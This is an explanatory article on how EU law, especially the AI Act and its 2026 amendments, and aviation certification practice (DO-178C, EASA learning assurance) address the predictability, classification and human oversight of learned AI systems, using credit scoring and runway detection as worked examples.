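# Legal requirements for predictability and human oversight of learned AI systems

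## Rule-based software, learned systems and the legal terms

Laws on the predictability and human oversight of AI set out what developers and users must do when they rely on software whose behaviour no person wrote down. Older rules mostly assume rule-based software, which follows instructions that people wrote and that an inspector can read, given enough time. A learned system's behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a machine-learning procedure has fitted to data, and an inspector can usually learn very little by reading them. Regulators therefore ask for other kinds of evidence and control, such as statistical tests, logs, a person able to intervene, and monitoring after release. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts many of these requirements into one law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and legislators amended it in July 2026. Medical,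 aviation, vehicle, weapons and data protection rules also cover some of these subjects, as do the laws of some US states.

### One loan, decided two ways

Suppose a lender's program decides on personal loan applications using one rule written by a credit officer. It refuses any applicant whose debt exceeds 40% of yearly income. Someone who earns €30,000 and owes €12,500 has a ratio of 41.7%, so the program refuses the application. With a debt of €12,000, the ratio would be exactly 40% and the application would pass.

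The lender could instead train a model. It collects the records of, say, 50,000 past loans, each with forty facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. A fitting procedure adjusts several thousand parameters until the default risks that the model computes match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender picks a cut-off, perhaps 8%, and refuses everyone above it. The same applicant might score 9.3% and be refused. People chose the data, the type of model and the cut-off, but nobody decided that this combination of debt, job and address should mean a refusal.

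Anyone can read the rule and dispute it (why 40%? why count student debt?), and anyone can trace a refusal to two inputs and one comparison. With the model, an engineer can replay every multiplication that led to 9.3%, but several thousand multiplications don't give an applicant a reason to contest. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, a public overview of the law, says rules are needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and so hard to tell whether a hiring or benefits decision was unfair. This isn't true of every learned system, since some lenders use scorecards with only ten or so fitted weights, which fit on a sheet of paper.

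The two kinds of system differ most in how thoroughly they can be tested. The rule divides all possible applicants along one line, so a tester needs only cases just below, at and just above 40%, plus a few unusual ones such as an income of zero. Testing every case is also feasible. With debt and income in steps of €1,000 up to €1 million, there are about a million pairs, which a laptop can run in seconds. A learned model with forty inputs, each with only ten possible values, has 10^40 input combinations, too many for any computer to test. It also has no known dividing line that would let the tester choose a few cases to represent the rest. Engineers can prove some narrow properties of some models, such as that more debt never lowers the computed risk. For most other questions, they test a sample and draw statistical conclusions from it.

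### Where the unpredictability comes from

Opacity, the difficulty of reading a reason out of the parameters, is one source of unpredictability. Another is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use, which could surprise the owner of even a perfectly readable model. If the 50,000 loans date from years of low interest rates and rates then triple, the model keeps computing the same risks from the same inputs while the true risks rise. Some shift is present from the first day, because the lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, but the model has to score everyone who applies, including the kinds of applicants the lender had always turned away.

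The loan model at least gives the same score for the same file. Many language models give varying answers to the same input, because the software picks each next word by a weighted random draw. If a lender used such a model to read bank statements and write recommendations, the model could recommend approval one day and refusal the next for identical documents.

Learning after release is another source of unpredictability. If the lender lets the system refit itself every night on the latest repayments, within weeks the version making the decisions will be one that nobody has tested. Developers can avoid this by freezing the parameters before release, so it is probably the easiest source of unpredictability for a regulator to control.

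Abilities that nobody specified are much harder to identify. A model that outputs one number can have few of them. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers build it into many different systems. One used by a lender may also draft contracts or give medical advice when a borrower asks. A tester working from the lender's list of requirements would have no reason to test for either ability.

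Rule-based software has some of these problems too. A bank with 3,000 lending rules, written over twenty years by people who have mostly left, can read each rule and still fail to foresee how they interact; forty yes-or-no conditions already allow about a trillion combinations. Bugs can also cause unexpected results. A program that divides debt by income may crash when the income field holds a zero, and one that receives monthly income where it expects a yearly figure will refuse almost anyone with a debt. Two processes that update the same record at once can produce different answers for the same file. A security hole is, in effect, an ability that nobody specified. Shift also affects the 40% rule, but only by making its lending decisions worse; its outputs stay as predictable as before. Fixed hand-written rules do not learn after release, though staff can edit them every day.

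The distinction between rule-based and learned systems is therefore less clear than the loan example suggests, and much of the practical difference is in how developers fix errors. A programmer can usually trace a bug to the line of code that causes it. A developer who discovers that the model misjudges the self-employed has no such line to correct, and has to add data or change the training, refit the model, and test everything again, since the new parameters may spoil answers that were right before.

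### How the AI Act divides the problem up

Predictability is one of several concerns behind the AI Act's requirements, but the Act has no single duty to be predictable. Recital 37 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements address, along with bias, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A recital explains a law but creates no duty of its own.

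The duties are in the articles:

- Article 9 requires risk management.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for data.
- Articles 11 to 13 require technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for use.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop a system in use.
- Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
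- Article 17 requires a quality management system across the developer's organisation, and Article 72 monitoring after release.

Data criteria and monitoring mainly address distribution shift, while documents and logs mainly address opacity. None of these duties makes the loan model as checkable as the 40% rule. They substitute for that kind of checking, and how well they do so is an empirical question.

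Mostly the same duties apply however the software was made. Article 10 is an exception. Under the wording the European Union adopted in 2026, a high-risk system developed without training models has to meet the data criteria only for its test data. The definition in Article 3(1) determines whether the 40% rule is an "AI system" at all, and that definition does not match the distinction between rule-based software and learned systems.

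The duties depend on each party's role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its authority in a professional activity. If a software house sells the loan model to a bank, the software house is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. A bank that turns a general chatbot into a credit scorer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then give the bank technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system.

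The intended purpose is the use that the provider declares for the system and tests it against. Tests on personal loans don't show how a model will perform on farm mortgages. The intended purpose also helps decide whether a system is high-risk, the category with the strictest duties. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring that can lead to people being denied a loan. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment. For products under Section B of Annex I, which includes civil aviation, few of the AI Act's articles apply directly, and the sector's own rules are to supply the substantive requirements instead. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B.

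A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the requirements before it is sold or used. For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment alone. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. Annex I products in Section A follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, for all of the AI Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

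### What harmonised standards do, and how far they have got

The Act's requirements are abstract. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. The Act leaves the detail to European technical standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

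A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. For AI, the Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, whose joint committee drafts the text. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not comply. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a standard on logging would not help in a dispute about accuracy.

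The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), dates the request to May 2023 and gives its deadline as April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance, and tension between speed and technical quality. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted a shortcut that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. After a positive consultation of national members, a standard can skip the final formal vote, and comments from the consultation are held for the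 next version.

One standard, EN 18286, has been adopted. It sets out the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard concerns how a provider runs its organisation, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" seems overstated. The other standards were still in development in October 2026, and the drafts listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité include those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. A vendor of loan models can therefore rely on a cited standard for its internal procedures, but no cited standard yet specifies how accurate or robust the model has to be.

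A non-governmental organisation also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about who writes these texts, arguing that private bodies were drafting far-reaching rules without enough transparency or inclusiveness. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, but two days later published a request that the Commission make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

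### The postponed timetable

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, dated 8 July, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. The European Union explains the delay in recitals 2 and 40: standards and guidance were late, many national authorities were not in place, and compliance without them would have cost more than legislators had expected. The main dates are now as follows.

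| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring |
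| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The delay is sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and merely gave the EU more time. This is close to right for the loan model, since the Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 9 and 12 to 15. It is less true of products. Machinery has moved to a different legal regime, and by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit the AI Act's own requirements.

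Systems already in service get an exemption as well as a delay. Under recital 39, a provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the duties start can keep supplying that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The recital gives no test for "significant", so a lender that refits the same model to newer loans every year cannot tell from the recital whether the exemption still holds.

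## Which software counts as AI in law

A lender that builds its own credit scorer must meet all the duties in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, but only if the scorer is an "AI system" under Article 3(1). A scorer outside that definition is exempt from these duties even if it refuses thousands of people a year. Breaching them can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, as the legal blog Data Protection Report notes. The main guide to the definition is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which first appeared in February and took its current form on 29 July.

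### Seven elements, one of them optional

The Commission splits the definition into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based. Quantum and even biological computers qualify, as long as they compute.
2. It operates with some level of autonomy.
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".
4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
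6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Most of these exclude very little. Every program is machine-based, and almost any useful output influences something. A system's objectives can be as simple as a formula for error that the fitting procedure is designed to reduce. These objectives differ from the system's intended purpose. The loan model's objective, for example, is to match past defaults, while its intended purpose is to help decide on personal loans. The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet. A person can type in the inputs, as long as the system then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The 40% debt rule might not meet this requirement, since the credit officer has in effect specified every output in advance, but the Commission deals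 with such programs under "infers" instead.

Adaptiveness means learning after release, so that the same input may later produce a different result. The European Commission treats it as optional because the definition uses the word "may". Requiring it would also let a provider escape the Act by freezing the system's parameters, which would be as hard to interpret as before. The Commission adds that an element of the definition can be present while developers build the system and absent while people use it. A model that learned once from 50,000 old loans and never learns again can still be an AI system.

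### What "infers" means

Recital 12 calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems. It says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It names two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which work from knowledge people have encoded.

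The European Commission reads "infer" more broadly than its everyday meaning and looks mainly at how developers built the system. Article 3(1) refers to inferring *how to* generate outputs, so classification depends on where the method of producing them came from. The loan model falls within the definition because a fitting procedure derived its parameters from data. The program with the 40% threshold also infers something in the everyday sense when it turns a debt and an income into a refusal, but it falls outside the definition because a credit officer wrote the threshold.

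An expert system has facts and rules supplied by specialists, and an inference engine, a general procedure that combines them to reach a conclusion about a new case. In the early systems for medical diagnosis, doctors supplied the links between symptoms and diseases, and the engine chained those links together for each patient. Paragraph 39 of the guidelines counts these systems as AI, even though people wrote every rule. According to the blog Data Protection Report, recital 12 contradicts itself because it excludes rules that people define but includes systems made of such rules, and the guidelines magnify the problem.

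The two halves of the recital can be partly reconciled. Developers write an expert system's rules but leave the engine to work out the steps from a case to a conclusion, whereas the author of the 40% program writes both. This distinction settles the clear cases, but not the status of a bank's 3,000 lending rules if they run in software that picks which rules to apply and in what order. In paragraph 55, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" but doesn't explain how they differ from the expert systems in paragraph 39.

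### What the Commission leaves out

Paragraphs 41 to 51 list four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

Basic data processing follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are an ordinary spreadsheet and a database filter that finds last month's customers. The 40% rule most likely belongs in this category. Classical heuristics are hand-written methods for finding a good enough answer quickly. The European Commission gives the example of a chess program that uses minimax, which looks ahead through the possible moves, assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible, and rates the resulting positions with a formula. The example is awkward because minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 lists search methods among the techniques that count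 as AI.

The other two groups can include learned systems. One covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods. For example, a machine-learning model may approximate cloud physics in a conventional weather simulation to make the forecast run faster. Another may predict network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth. The other group covers simple predictors, such as a program that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. The Commission acknowledges that some of these technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them because a "basic statistical learning rule" can match their performance.

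| | Counts as AI | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the rules | Expert systems for medical diagnosis; language software built on grammar rules | Database filters; the minimax chess program |
| Fitted to data | Spam filters; fraud detection trained on labelled transactions | Learned shortcuts in weather simulation; predictors that use a past average |

The legal line, then, is not the line between rule-based software and learned systems. Each kind of software appears on both sides of it.

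### Three credit scorers

Consider three ways of scoring the applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €12,500.

A fixed scorecard adds up points for each answer. It might award 40 points for a debt ratio below 20%, 25 for a ratio from 20% to 40% and 10 above that, plus points for years in the same job, and approve anyone who reaches 60. If credit officers chose those points from experience, people alone defined the rules and the scorecard is outside the Act. Many lenders instead fit a statistical model to past loans and turn its weights into points. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), a paper that applies the definition to credit scoring, notes that implementations often combine logistic regression with partly automated binning, in which software chooses the bands for a variable such as income. Two identical scorecards could therefore differ in legal status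 because of how their points were chosen.

A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs, *z*, into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose that the lender's analysts choose two inputs and the fitting procedure returns

*z* = −3.2 + 3.0 × (debt ratio) − 0.08 × (years in current job).

With a debt ratio of 0.417 and four years in the job, *z* is −2.27 and the probability of default is about 9.4%, so a lender with an 8% cut-off refuses the loan. Analysts picked the inputs, but the three coefficients came from the data. That looks like machine learning as recital 12 describes it, yet many readers think paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes it, and the regression's status remains uncertain. In *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), the consultancy Advisense expects a regression with hand-picked variables and fixed coefficients to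 fall outside the legal definition because it lacks autonomy and adaptability. It treats models that select their own variables differently. These reasons for excluding the regression are weak, because adaptiveness is optional and the regression has as much autonomy as any other scorer that computes a result from typed inputs.

A boosted-tree model consists of perhaps several hundred small decision trees, which the software builds one after another. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up all the trees' outputs. One tree may check whether the debt ratio exceeds 35% and then whether the applicant moved house in the past year. The software chooses these checks and thresholds itself, using loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". This is supervised learning, the first kind of machine learning that the Commission describes, so the model is almost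 certainly an AI system. Read literally, the exclusion for simple predictors would exempt even a boosted-tree model if a basic rule performed just as well. Data Protection Report notes that the guidelines draw no clear line between basic and advanced methods, but a lender would take a large risk by relying on that reading of the exclusion.

All three scorers do the same job. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and the passages on credit do not distinguish between techniques. They exclude some uses, such as scoring companies, deciding on travel loans, or detecting fraud where that is the main purpose. For an ordinary personal loan, only Article 3(1) could separate the three scorers. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of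 "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the practical difficulty for banks comes before they consult the high-risk list, when they work out which of their systems are AI and where each one begins and ends. A later modification could also bring an excluded system into scope.

### The dispute over logistic regression

An earlier draft of the Act listed logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*. The final text names no individual methods. In January 2024, financial firms asked legislators not to disrupt credit scoring, in the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024). The firms said credit scoring rests mostly on "traditional and straightforward statistical techniques" such as logistic regression and decision trees. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) later reported, in *Financial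 sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, that a dispute between Commission departments over regression had delayed the guidelines. The guidelines came out a day later, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, described regression as excluded, as the firms had requested.

The wording of paragraph 42 is ambiguous. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is excluded, or only the tools for speeding it up, in which case the paragraph would not exclude a credit score calculated by regression.

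The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes the narrower view of the exclusion. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve computing performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". The ICCL argues that using regression to decide who receives a public benefit involves adjusting the decision-making model, so the Act applies. It also argues that the guidelines conflict with recital 12, which says inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of these should take a system beyond basic processing, yet the Commission accepts that the excluded methods can infer and still calls them basic. The ICCL calls it "bizarre" to treat many years of use as a sign that a system is basic, and also objects to using performance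 as a test. It was writing about the February text, but the sentences it quotes remain in the July version.

The best case for the Commission also starts from recital 12, under which the definition should exclude "simpler traditional software systems". That exclusion would have little effect if any software with a fitted number counted as AI, because even a trend line in a spreadsheet is fitted. Long use is at least a rough sign that people know how a method fails, and Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, adds that regression models are deterministic and interpretable and do not change after release. An applicant can inspect and dispute the three weights in the example above. Existing financial law also puts strict rules on such models.

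These arguments are convincing for averages and trend lines but much less so for credit scoring. A frozen boosted-tree model is also deterministic and stable, so interpretability is nearly the only ground left for treating regression differently, and a regression with two hundred inputs is hard to interpret. Age is a poor test because every method gets older. Gradient boosting, the usual way of building boosted trees, dates from around 2000. In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission justifies listing credit scoring by the danger of discrimination and of losing access to essential services, and a regression fitted to a biased lending history can cause both. The ICCL seems to have the stronger position on the legal text.

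A lender cannot treat either view as settled law. The guidelines are not binding. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025), the Commission says they should "evolve over time". Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

A pending Bulgarian case could give the Court of Justice a chance to interpret the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). In a dispute between two insurers, the expert's report relies on software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia District Court asks whether a high-risk AI system can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". But the Court of Justice may never reach Article 3(1). EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25,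 DZI* points out that the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems for judicial authorities, and an expert witness isn't one. An earlier request from the same Bulgarian court, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), concerned automatically generated phone bills and asked about explanations and access to algorithms, not about the definition.

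### Where the Act does separate techniques

Once a system meets the definition and is high-risk, its technique matters in two places. One is Article 10(6), which applies the data criteria only to test data when developers build a system without training a model. For example, an expert system that assesses benefit claims for a welfare agency has no training data to examine, but its developers still need test claims that are relevant and represent the people who apply. The same paragraph applies the new Article 4a(1) to that test data. Article 4a(1) lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, under strict conditions when they cannot otherwise find and correct bias. Article 10(6) is also good evidence that the Act covers more than learned systems, since it would be pointless if every high-risk AI system were trained.

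The other place is the new Annex XIV, a list of codes for notified bodies, the outside assessors. A body that applies for designation has to state which codes it wants to cover. Some codes refer to product laws and some to biometric uses, while the rest describe the technology:

| Technology | Separate codes for |
|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | Expert and knowledge-based systems, with search and optimisation (one code) |
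| Machine learning | Structured data; signals and audio; text; images and video; systems that learn from their environment |
| Generative AI | Generative systems, including those based on general-purpose AI models (one code) |
| Emerging AI | Anything the other codes miss, including agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks in several steps (one code) |

An assessor of software that reads X-rays would need the code for medical devices and the code for images. The European Union explains in recital 43 that the list should ensure assessors are competent in the systems they examine. The codes therefore affect who may assess a system but not the requirements it must meet. They don't affect credit-scoring software, because its providers assess it themselves.

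### The narrowed "safety component"

Whether AI inside a product is high-risk often depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Union revised the definition in 2026 because the old one did not explain "safety function" and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar purposes.

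In a lift, software that predicts where passengers will call it, to shorten the wait, serves convenience and is normally not a safety component. A camera system that recognises a hand in the closing door and stops the door has a safety function. An energy-saving controller is a safety component under Article 6(1b) if a malfunction could move the car with its doors open, even if the provider describes its purpose as performance optimisation. Under Article 6(1c), if a product needs an outside assessment only because of, for example, radio interference that endangers nobody, that assessment does not help to make its AI high-risk.

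The narrowing may be smaller than it sounds, since any component whose failure endangers people or property still qualifies. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition of a safety component as independent of similar terms in product laws. A lift manufacturer therefore can't simply reuse the list of safety components in lift law. A door sensor with hand-written logic may be vital to safety and still fall outside the Act, because it isn't an AI system.

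### A law that ignores the technique

Data protection law mostly avoids this classification work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, whether the software uses boosted trees, a regression or a credit officer's list of points. In the SCHUFA case, which EU Law Radar summarises, a credit agency calculated only a probability and a bank made the lending decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the Court now has to consider an online shop's automatic refusal to let customers pay later or in instalments because of a credit rating. The 40% rule can be outside the AI Act and still fall under Article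 22 if it refuses loans with no person involved.

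## How written code and trained models are certified in aviation

Civil aviation mostly follows its own rules rather than the AI Act's articles. Its authorities have decades of experience certifying written code and are now working out what evidence to accept for a trained model. An aircraft that carries a neural network needs evidence for both the trained model and the written code that runs it.

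### The proof for written code

DO-178C is a software standard that the American body RTCA published jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), a paper on autonomous aircraft, calls it the primary document by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada approve commercial aerospace software. A safety assessment of the aircraft first gives each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst likely effect of its failure.

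| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

At levels A to C, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every line of code back to a requirement. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that this is meant to ensure that each line is there for a reason and no requirement has been forgotten. Suppose a horn is required to sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and either the landing gear is not down or the flaps are not set for landing. An inspector can point to the line of code that does this. If another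 line silences the horn and no requirement calls for it, the developer must justify that line or delete it.

Structural coverage is a second check for code that no requirement calls for. Developers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

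Level A demands the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Each condition in a decision has to change the outcome while the other conditions stay fixed. The horn rule has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Below 500 feet | Gear not down | Flaps not set | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent |
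| 3 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, so they show that height matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the gear, and tests 3 and 4 for the flaps. At level C, test 1 alone would be enough because it runs the whole statement. At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough. Both of those tests would pass even if the programmer had reversed the flap check by mistake. Test 3 would catch the error, because the horn would sound with the flaps correctly set. The number of tests saved grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

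MC/DC still does not prove that the code is correct. If the programmer leaves out the brackets, many programming languages will read the rule as "(low and gear not down) or flaps not set". All four tests will pass, but the horn will sound throughout the cruise, when the flaps are always retracted. Replacing test 2 with a high aircraft that has its gear down and flaps retracted would also satisfy MC/DC, and would expose the mistake. The method is persuasive because it combines readable code, a reason for every line, and tests that run all of it.

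IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, is the counterpart for industrial plants and machinery. It grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and recommends more rigorous techniques at each higher level, including MC/DC at SIL 4. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 or above.

### Why the same proof fails for a network

If a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image replaces the horn rule, the requirement might be that it locates the runway's edges to within two metres. That requirement applies to the network as a whole, so an engineer who picks one of its million weights has no specific requirement to trace it to. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can interpret the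 weights, so engineers cannot reconstruct the links between weights and requirements afterwards either.

Coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and it executes the same lines for every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would not change that figure. A tester could also ask for one test that activates each neuron and another that leaves it inactive, but no requirement specifies when a particular neuron should be active. Coverage no longer reveals functions that nobody asked for, which is the purpose of measuring it.

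*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks are hard to certify partly because DO-178C assumes that the same input always gives the same output, and neural networks break this assumption. That is true of language models that choose words by a random draw, but it doesn't explain the difficulty with a runway detector whose weights are frozen, which can be as repeatable as the horn rule. The paper also quotes a better description from an EASA research project, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The requirement about two metres can still be tested, but only on a sample of images, and traceability and coverage no longer provide assurance about images outside that sample.

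### Learning assurance

EASA's approach to certifying trained models is called learning assurance. It involves checking the data and training for errors, because the weights can't be inspected for them, and then showing that the finished model performs as required on new inputs. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA considered guaranteeing performance on new inputs the main challenge. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean did some of the groundwork in a joint project on a real runway detector. They recommended checking the data, the learning process and the running model separately.

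Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through larger and larger tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The written code around the model is still assessed under DO-178C.

The work starts with the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to perform. For the runway detector this could be daylight, paved runways 20 to 60 metres wide, visibility above 5 kilometres, and an approach angle between 2 and 4 degrees. It is similar to the AI Act's intended purpose, but it consists of parameters that a tester can measure instead of a description in words. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes it as a key part of the developer's argument, and all the later steps depend on it. A condition that nobody listed,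 such as low sun reflecting off wet tarmac, will probably be missing from both the training data and the tests.

Developers then have to document where each image came from, check the labels, keep separate sets for training, validation and testing, and show that the images cover the domain without serious gaps. Coverage is hard to achieve. Five parameters with ten ranges each give 100,000 combinations, too many to test in flight, so the developer has to argue that the combinations without images resemble those that have them.

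Training should be repeatable, and the records should let an auditor trace each version of the model to its data and settings. A developer who wants to use the training process as evidence must also have the training tools qualified. EASA prefers that developers rely on those tools as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model that training produces.

Then the developer has to show generalisation, meaning that performance on the test images will hold for new ones. EASA asks for a numerical bound. The simplest one says that if *n* test images are independent random draws from the domain, then with 95% confidence

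true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 10,000 images the added margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that fails on 0.5% of them has a true error rate of at most 1.7%. Sharper formulas give a smaller margin when errors are rare. None of these formulas is valid if the images come from three sunny airports and the aircraft then flies to a rainy one, such as Bergen, because the independence assumption fails. The margins are also much larger than the rate aviation allows for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours, although an error on one image does not necessarily cause a failed landing.

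The model is also tested for stability, meaning that a slight change in brightness or some sensor noise should not change where it detects the runway. Developers also have to check that the model still works after it is moved from the powerful computers used for training to the small processor on board, where engineers often store the weights with fewer digits. Once the aircraft is in service, recorded data has to support safety monitoring and accident investigation. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, lists performance degradation and data drift among the problems authorities should ask about.

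The methods for meeting these objectives are much less settled than the objectives themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. EASA commissioned research on the question, and EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none in items at level A or B. That limit seems to fit the evidence, since nobody has agreed on a substitute for the MC/DC and decision coverage that apply at those levels.

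### Levels of human-machine teaming

EASA also classifies AI by how it shares work with people:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1, assistance | Supports the user's analysis or choice | Decides |
| 2, teaming | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Oversees |
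| 3, advanced automation | Carries out operations | Intervenes rarely or not at all in real time |

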